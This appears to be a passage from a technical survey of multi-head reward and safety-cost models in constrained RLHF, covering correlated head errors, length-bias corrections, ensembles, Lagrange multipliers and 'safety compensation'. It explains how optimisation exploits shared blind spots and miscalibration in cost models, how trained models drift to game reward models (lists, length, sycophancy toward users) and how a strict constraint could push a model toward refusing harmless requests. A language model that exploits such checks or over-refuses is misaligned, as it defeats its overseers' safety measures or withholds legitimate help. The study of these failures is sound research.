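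Ratings of different qualities can correlate because of a halo effect or because good responses tend to be good in several ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 ratings by GPT-4o and found that correctness, completeness and style mostly followed one common factor, with loadings of 0.81 to 0.84, while safety had a loading of only 0.10. These figures alone do not show whether the pattern came from a halo effect or from real differences in quality.

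Human ratings show how much such correlations depend on the texts. *HelpSteer2* (2024) compares its ratings with those of an earlier dataset, HelpSteer. The correlations with helpfulness were:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence became a weaker predictor partly because stronger language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses and nearly all of them were coherent. Correctness and helpfulness shared 89% of their variance in HelpSteer2, so two heads would have few examples to learn the difference from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched annotators' written reasons for preferring a response and found words about correctness in 49% of them, coherence in 50% and verbosity in 31%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so one preference often reflects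 several attributes.

In the extreme case, two harms always have the same severity in the training texts. A threat head that outputs h₁ then fits the labels exactly as well as one that outputs h₂ or any weighted average of the two. Training on more texts of the same kind will not separate the correct head from the others, because that requires texts that contain one harm without the other.

### ENCORE's ten safety heads

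In *ENCORE*, the published version of the ten-head study discussed earlier, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how to combine heads of unequal quality. With GPT-4's help, they chose ten safety rules from a list of 100, including one against stereotyping by race, gender or sexual orientation. They took about 70,000 pairs of responses from the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues and from PKU-SafeRLHF. A single language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, rated every response on every rule.

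For each rule, Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale and low when most of them are the same. They also measured the rule's accuracy, which is how often it gave the higher rating to the response people preferred. Rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on the first dataset, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined.

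They then trained the ten heads to predict the ratings, and gave the head for rule k the weight

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

where Hₖ is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ controls how strongly entropy matters. They set τ to 2. With only two rules, of entropy 0.5 and 1.5, the exponentials are 0.779 and 0.472, so the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. The weights need no further training, because the entropies come directly from the ratings.

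The table shows accuracy on the safety tasks of RewardBench. The rows use the same heads and differ only in how they combine them. The last column repeats the experiment with a Llama 3 backbone.

| Combination | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule picked at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Weights from a trained network | 86.0% | – |
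| Entropy weights | 88.5% | 83.1% |

On Llama 3.1, the gain over equal weights is 22 of 740 test pairs. Seventeen of these come from Do Not Answer, and the other five come from XSTest's harmless requests. Averaging the five rules with the lowest entropy did better than picking rules at random, but not as well as weighting all ten.

Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem. If the weights start near zero and are trained to fit people's preferences, a rule with maximum entropy keeps a weight near zero. But the theorem wrongly assumes that a rule with maximum entropy does not rate better responses higher. A rule that gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected one a 0 is always right, yet it has the highest entropy possible with two values, because half of its ratings are 1 and half are 0.

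The reverse problem matters more for safety. A rule for a rare harm has low entropy because most responses don't break it. If 1% of responses break a rule, its entropy is 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a rule that half of them break. With only these two rules, the rare one gets 58% of the weight. A rule that no response breaks has zero entropy and gets the most weight, although it provides no information. By contrast, the theorem's reasoning implies that training would leave a small weight on a rule that rarely separates two responses, because such a rule contributes little to the gradient.

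The reported correlations partly answer this objection. If ties count as errors, as they do in Li and colleagues' accuracy formula, a rule that responses rarely break would have both low entropy and low accuracy. Several such rules would have weakened the correlation, so the ten chosen rules probably apply often enough. But they were meant to be the most important and representative of the 100, and a rule for a rare harm might behave differently.

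Giving a rare rule a high weight also does little damage when the aim is to rank responses. If two responses get the same rating on a rule, the rule does not affect the gap between them. The weight matters more if the total has to stay below a limit. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight given to a rule that a response doesn't break reduces the effect of the rules it does break.

ENCORE measures how well the heads predict preferences together, not whether they measure different things. One result suggests they overlap a good deal. The head for a single rule picked at random ranked the refusal higher in 99.3% of the pairs with offensive requests and 98.4% of the XSTest pairs that call for a refusal, averaged over three draws. A head that responded only to its own rule should have shown little preference in many of these pairs. The heads may partly score safety in general, which they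 could have learned from a halo effect in Llama 3's ratings. But a refusal also tends to satisfy every rule, so only matched pairs could show whether the heads measure different things.

### Separating length from quality

Two methods from 2024 were designed to remove the effect of response length from a reward model's score, because reward models often gave longer responses higher scores whether or not they were better.

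Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained two heads on a shared backbone, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two scores had to predict people's preferences, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For each response, they added the term

|corr(q, L)| − corr(ℓ, L)

where q is the quality score, ℓ the length score and L the number of tokens in the response. This term is smallest when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it. Another term pushed the weights of the two heads towards right angles. After training, they discarded the length head and used only the quality head to train a language model.

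The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. People preferred the longer response in 66% of these pairs, so always choosing the longer one would have been nearly as accurate. The quality head was more accurate than the ordinary reward model when people preferred the shorter response (45.4% compared with 39.3%) and less accurate when they preferred the longer one (82.4% compared with 86.8%). At similar lengths, human raters also preferred responses from language models trained with the quality head to responses from models trained with the ordinary reward model.

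These accuracies imply that the quality head still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Its correlation with length could still be near zero because *ODIN* calculates it across responses to many prompts. If responses to prompts that call for long answers happen to get lower scores, this can cancel out the head's tendency to score longer responses higher within each prompt.

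Two heads can have weights at right angles and still produce correlated scores. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.4 and each head uses only one of them, the heads' scores also have a correlation of 0.4.

ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs that Wang and colleagues fitted on a frozen backbone, removes the influence of length after training. Most of its outputs were highly correlated with its own verbosity score, so each output rᵢ becomes

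rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

The constant λᵢ makes the adjusted score's rank correlation with verbosity zero on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. A small network then weights the adjusted scores based on the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench overall and 92.2 on its safety tasks, while the single-score model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6 and 87.8. The two models differ in their outputs, weighting and correction for verbosity, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

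*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, because earlier corrections often assumed a straight line. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published correction of this kind on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now favoured shorter responses on one benchmark, and all five favoured longer ones on another. Checking only the overall correlation would have missed these preferences.

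### When removing a correlation removes signal

Setting a correlation to zero is the right correction only if the true quantities are unrelated. Suppose two harms each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and that head 1 reports h₁ + a·h₂. On average, the score then rises by a + ρ for each unit of h₂. The leak contributes a, and the harms' real tendency to occur together contributes ρ. Removing the whole correlation means subtracting (a + ρ)·h₂, which leaves

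h₁ − ρ·h₂

The correction replaces a leak of a with a leak of −ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two harms. If two accurate heads measure harms with a correlation of 0.4 and the developer corrects both this way, each ends up with a leak of −0.4. A response with both harms then gets a total of 1.2 instead of 2. The correction should subtract a·h₂ instead, and matched pairs can estimate a even when the harms are correlated.

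The same reasoning applies to ArmoRM's correction for verbosity. In HelpSteer, human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity correlated at 0.26, so removing the correlation would penalise some responses that were helpful because they gave more detail. In HelpSteer2 the correlation was 0.06, and removing it would have changed little. A developer who estimated the correction on the first dataset and applied it to ratings like those in the second would get a correlation of about −0.19, again assuming equal variances.

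Some newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems, then lengthened the correct solutions from about 171 words to 477 on average without changing the answers. An older model then chose the correct solution more often, but several newer ones, trained on data selected to avoid a preference for length, chose it less often.

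Fein and colleagues correct such biases inside the model. They average the backbone's final features separately over long and short versions of the same solutions, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction. They then remove that direction from the features before the head uses them. On new prompts, this reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and accuracy in choosing mathematics solutions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Because the long and short versions differ mainly in length, the method is closer to a matched-pair test than to removing an overall correlation.

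The same correction can remove a bias from one model and useful information from another. Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models favoured a statement of high confidence more when the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing only half of each direction left the second model's correlation unchanged. The first model had mostly rewarded confidence regardless of correctness, while the second had used it as a sign of correctness.

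Researchers could not find a clean way to correct reward models' preference for agreeing with the user. On questions that the models could answer correctly on their own, they still favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other losses. A developer may face the same problem with two harms whose features overlap, since removing one harm's influence from a head could also remove some of the information the head uses to predict its own harm.

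A correction can also move the problem to an attribute that nobody is measuring. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model became more confident in its answers and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

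They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response is known. The outcome depends on which responses the language model learns to write. Matched pairs built from an old dataset have the same limitation, so a developer would need to repeat the test on responses from the newly trained model and check every head, not just the corrected one.

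## How shared errors reach the safety constraint

A safety constraint usually depends on an average of scores over thousands of responses. If a head scores one response too low and the next too high, the errors nearly cancel. Errors do more damage when several heads make them on the same responses, when they mostly go in one direction, or when training favours the responses whose harm the heads underestimate.

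### Totals and second checks

Suppose a developer adds up the scores of five heads, and each head's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If every two heads' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the total has a standard deviation of

0.2 × √(5 + 20ρ)

Suppose a safety cost estimate is the sum of five heads' scores, and each head's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the total error is 0.45 if the heads' errors are independent and 0.82 if each pair has a correlation of 0.6. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, a response whose true total is 1 point above the developer's blocking threshold is not blocked 1.3% of the time with independent errors and 11% of the time with correlated ones. If all five heads also score this kind of response 0.1 too low on average, the total is 0.5 too low on average, whatever the correlation.

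Correlation also weakens a second check. If two predictors of the same harm each miss 10% of harmful texts, the share that both miss is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

or 1% with independent errors and 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, the backup misses 55% of the texts that the first predictor missed. With three such predictors, the pairwise correlations no longer settle the answer. All three could miss as little as 1% of harmful texts or as much as 5.5%.

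Ten heads for ten harms do not check one another in this way, because a privacy head is not meant to flag threats that the threat head missed. They can still fail together. For example, if the backbone represents a rare language poorly, all ten may give low scores to harmful texts in that language.

### The multiplier and the scale of the scores

In constrained training, errors act through the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. A simple version updates it by

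λ ← max( 0, λ + η(estimated cost − d) )

where d is the limit and η the step size. Suppose that the true average cost is 0.6 and the limit is 0.5. With η = 0.1, an accurate head raises λ by 0.01 per update. A head whose scores are all half as large as they should be reports 0.3, so λ falls by 0.02 per update. Starting from 1, it reaches zero after 50 updates if the cost stays the same. The language model can then become more harmful until its true average cost is 1, when the head finally reports 0.5.

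With a limit of zero, halving the scores does not change their sign, so a true cost of 0.6 still raises λ, but by 0.03 per update instead of 0.06. Each unit of λ also penalises harm half as much as it should, so the penalty on true cost grows only a quarter as fast. Given enough time, training still enforces the correct limit.

More generally, if the estimated cost is s times the true cost plus an offset b, training enforces a limit on true cost of

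(d − b) / s

Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the limit. A limit of 0.5 becomes 1, which is looser, but a limit of −3 becomes −6, which is stricter. The shrunken scores of the mixed-objective models described earlier could therefore make a constraint looser or tighter, depending on the sign of the limit. Scale errors don't affect a limit of zero if they change all scores by the same factor, but otherwise they can. For example, if 90% of responses score −1 and 10% score 12, the average is 0.3, which exceeds the limit. Halving only the positive scores lowers the average to −0.3, which meets it.

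The update that Dai and colleagues used in Safe RLHF works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − d)

where α is a learning rate and the average is a moving one. Here λ never reaches zero, but it recovers slowly from a low value. With α = 0.01, their setting for the first round, an average cost 6 points above the limit raises λ by about 6% per update when λ is 1 and by only 0.6% when λ is 0.1. A period of underestimated costs can therefore weaken the penalty long after the estimates have improved.

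A fixed penalty weight has no such feedback, so halving the cost scores halves the penalty for the whole run. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

### How optimisation selects errors

Errors that average zero over ordinary responses no longer average zero once a developer selects responses by their scores. Suppose that the true costs of a model's responses to a prompt and a predictor's errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The developer draws 16 responses and returns the one with the lowest estimated cost. On average, its estimated cost is 0.64 below the mean for all responses, but its true cost is only 0.44 below, so the predictor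 underestimates its cost by 0.20.

The share of the apparent improvement that is error equals the error variance divided by the sum of the error variance and the variance of the true costs. Averaging several predictors of the same cost lowers this share, but correlation limits how far:

| Cost estimate | Share of the apparent improvement that is error |
|---|---|
| One predictor | 31% |
| Mean of five, independent errors | 8% |
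| Mean of five, correlation 0.6 | 23% |
| Mean of unlimited predictors, correlation 0.6 | 21% |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes this limit as an effective number of predictors, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) for J predictors with correlation ρ. Five predictors with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.7. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on accuracy. If each predictor alone is right 84% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding more predictors can't raise accuracy above 92%.

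Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from selection. Stated for costs, the expected underestimate for the chosen response is at most

√( 2v ln n )

plus any offset that applies to every response to the prompt. Here n is the number of responses and v bounds the spread of the averaged error. With an error standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.47 for 16 responses and 0.74 for 1,000. The offset does not affect which response wins, but it does affect whether the average cost appears to meet a limit. The bound also assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

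A blind spot can break that assumption. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is harmful in a way that gets it the lowest possible cost score. A developer who always returns the first response will return one of these 0.1% of the time. Picking the lowest-cost response out of 16 raises this to 1.6%, and picking from 1,000 raises it to 63%. A second predictor without the blind spot would give these responses a high cost, but one that shares it would also give them a low cost.

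Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Suppose that training maximises r − λc with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the original model. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to

exp( (r − λc) / β )

If the cost model underestimates a response's cost by e, this factor is exp(λe/β) times too large. With β = 0.5 and e = 1, it is about 7.4 times too large when λ = 1 and about 400 times too large when λ = 3. A stricter limit usually requires a larger λ, so tightening the constraint also amplifies the effect of the cost model's errors.

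In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding result for errors in a reward model and conclude that the loss from these errors grows exponentially with their size and with 1/β. The exponential growth applies to the weight of individual responses. If the true reward has a fixed range, the average loss cannot exceed that range.

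Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that as a developer averages more reward models drawn independently from the same training process, the language model converges to the one that the process's average reward model would produce. Averaging therefore removes errors that differ between runs but keeps every error the runs share. The theorem matches earlier experiments with ensembles, though they ran no ensemble experiments of their own.

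### Reward model ensembles, 2023 and 2024

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether using several reward models together could stop a language model from exploiting the errors of a single one. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses in place of human annotators, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments, they first flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, differing only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

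Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For costs, the highest score would replace the lowest. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. Using the lowest score or the penalized mean kept the true score from falling as selection became stronger, but using the plain mean did not when the labels were noisy.

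Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline in the true score, but eliminated it only when training also included a small penalty for drift, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference labels. They used the 25 reward models described earlier to compare ensembles of five from separate pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, they drew several summaries and kept the one that scored highest. They then used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the original language model. The chosen summary won 90% of the time with separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% with ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3%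 with a single reward model.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. When a separate language model judged the reinforcement learning results instead, it found more cases where further training made the responses worse.

Even separately pretrained reward models in an ensemble made the same mistakes. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the ensemble, roughly half were. In the summarisation task, summaries became twice as long. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's responses far from the labelled data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

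The separately pretrained models had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same text collection. Using separate weights removed some of their shared error, but the common data could preserve the rest. Giving each harm predictor its own backbone may therefore not make the predictors independent.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one backbone. All three predicted the same preferences, and the lowest of their scores served as the reward. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the true score. In reinforcement learning, the three heads did better than a single reward model and about as well as three separate ones, which need much more memory.

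This result is encouraging for shared backbones, but the separate reward models used for comparison were not fully independent, since they also came from one pretrained model. It is also unclear how much three linear heads can differ. If they train on the same features and labels until their loss stops falling, they should end up almost identical. Ahmed and colleagues trained the heads for one pass through the data, compared with three for the separate models, and this shorter training may have preserved some of the heads' initial differences.

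Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to actual errors on summarisation tasks. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with a separate low-rank adapter for each member resisted exploitation better than ensembles with separate linear heads. Both findings suggest that the members of an ensemble need to differ in more than their last layer.

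### Tests with models from different families

Newer experiments combine models from different developers, which should have fewer errors in common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average confidence that a solution was right across four language models: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

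The experiment does not prove that all four models shared a blind spot. A plain average can rise because one model becomes much more confident, and one of the four was the model in training. Coste and colleagues had warned that the mean does not protect against a single faulty model. A test that used the lowest of the four scores would show whether the models failed together.

Afrin and Shihab measured the overlap directly. They scored responses with judges from three model families and treated the difference from a judge outside the ensembles as the error. Four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56.

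That figure may be too pessimistic because the reference judge also makes errors, and these enter the measured error of every other judge. Suppose four judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has errors with a variance of 0.5. The four judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33, which gives an effective number of 2 judges when the true number is 4. Afrin and Shihab show that using two reference judges can remove this distortion, but only if their errors are independent of each other and of the errors of the judges under test.

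A second experiment avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, a small language model wrote 32 solutions, and the judges chose one. Compared with a single judge, averaging five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced the overestimate of the chosen solution's quality much more clearly, by 0.107 on the judges' common scale. The plain mean chose a correct solution for 10% of the problems, and no other way of combining the scores did so significantly more often. A perfect judge would have chosen one for about 37%. The model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

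Disagreement between predictors cannot reveal an error that they all share. If five heads all score a response 0.2, its true cost could be 0.2 or 0.8, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Disagreement can even fall while the error of the mean prediction grows. In the example with five predictors of the same cost, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 reduces the expected disagreement, measured as a variance, by 60% but makes the error variance of their mean 3.4 times as large.

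A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the predictors, such as human labels on the trained model's own responses. If annotators find no harmful responses in a random sample of 300, the true share of harmful responses is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses, again with none labeled harmful. Guaranteeing a limit on the predictors' errors can take far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived such a guarantee, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000.

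Retraining the predictors on new responses also helps. In each of their three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected labels on responses from the latest language model and trained a new cost model. The cost model distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and 84.5% in the second, when the data first included prompts researchers had written to provoke failures. A cost model that is accurate on one round's responses may therefore be much less accurate on the next round's.

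### Safety compensation

Even when scores are accurate, very safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average, as described earlier. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

One experiment started from a language model that already met the average constraint even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under that constraint did not make the model safer, because it could meet the constraint without changing its unsafe responses.

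Their method, RePO (rectified policy optimization), counts only positive costs. It trains on

r − λ · max(c, 0)

so a response with a cost of −10 earns no more credit than one with a cost of 0. In their example, one response costs −10 and another costs 5. The average cost of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the average of max(c, 0) is 2.5, so training continues to penalise the second response. The multiplier rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls, up to a fixed maximum.

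Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two language models. The table shows the average cost, the share of responses with a cost of zero or less, and the share that GPT-4 judged safe:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca 7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca 7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
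| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation. Its average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet 23% of its responses had costs above zero. RePO reduced that share to 8.5%, but it also lowered the average cost much further, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger overall penalty. A fairer comparison would give Safe RLHF a cost limit low enough to match RePO's average cost.

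GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may come from responses that exploit errors in the cost model, since the same model was used for training and for measuring the costs in the table.

An average constraint can still be useful despite compensation. In Dai and colleagues' own evaluation, people judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Those rounds also included new prompts, labels and cost models, so the limit on average cost accounts for only part of the reduction.

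### Which constraints depend on calibration

An average constraint depends heavily on calibration because the zero point and the relative size of every score both affect the result. RePO needs an accurate zero point but is less sensitive to scale. Halving every score leaves the same responses above zero and only weakens their penalty, which a larger λ can restore. But if every score is 1 too low, responses with true costs between 0 and 1 receive no penalty.

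Random errors also no longer cancel out when training ignores negative scores. For a response exactly on the border, an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 produces an average measured violation of 0.08. A language model whose responses all lie on the border would therefore always appear to break the constraint. Since RePO's multiplier never falls, such errors could push the model towards refusing harmless requests.

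A second alternative addresses uncertainty from small samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends Safe RLHF by testing the language model on held-out data and releasing it only if it meets a safety limit with high probability. In a simple version of this test, the average cost plus a margin for sampling error must stay below the limit. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the test uses 1,000 responses, a 95% margin is about 0.52.

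The guarantee covers chance differences between the sample and the full population of responses, but not errors in the cost model. If the cost model scores every response one unit too low, a larger test sample makes the developer more confident in the wrong average. At any confidence level, a limit on average cost still allows safety compensation.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average safety cost with a requirement on the whole distribution of costs, called first-order stochastic dominance. For every cost t, the share of the trained model's responses with a safety cost above t must be no larger than the reference model's share. If 5% of the reference model's responses have a cost above 10, at most 5% of the trained model's responses may exceed 10, however safe the others are.

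This requirement depends only on the order of the scores, provided that the same cost model scores both language models. The table compares the constraints when the scores have a uniform error:

| Constraint | If every score is halved | If every score is 1 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most d | True limit becomes 2d | True limit becomes d + 1 |
| Average cost at most d, with high confidence | True limit becomes 2d | True limit becomes d + 1 |
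| No response above zero | No change | Responses with true costs up to 1 pass |
| Dominance over a reference model | No change | No change |

The dominance constraint allows as many severe responses as the reference model produces, so it is a weak standard when the reference model is unsafe. The method also uses an approximation to make the constraint differentiable, and the size of the resulting penalty probably depends on the scale of the scores. None of the four constraints protects against a blind spot, because a harmful response with a very low score counts as safe under all of them.

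### One limit for each harm

Constrained training can handle a separate limit for each harm, but Dai et al., Peng et al. and Chittepu et al. each used a single safety cost, so their experiments don't show how a language model would respond to ten limits at once.

Separate limits would prevent a low cost for one harm from offsetting a high cost for another. If the average cost is −1 for threats and 0.4 for privacy violations, the total of −0.6 meets a limit of zero, but the privacy cost exceeds its own limit of zero. Separate limits would also require less calibration. A total is meaningful only if all the heads use the same unit, whereas with a limit of zero for each harm, each multiplier can adapt to the scale of its own head. Leakage could still cause privacy violations to raise the penalty for threats, and a blind spot in the backbone could make all ten limits look satisfied at once.

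A separate average does little to control a rare harm. Suppose that 0.1% of responses violate privacy and score 10, while the rest score −5. The average is −4.985. If violations become twice as common, it rises only to −4.97, which would not trigger a limit of zero. The average of max(c, 0) doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, but it is sensitive to false alarms. If the head mistakenly gives a score of 1 to 1% of all responses, these errors add about 0.01, as much as the real violations did before they doubled.
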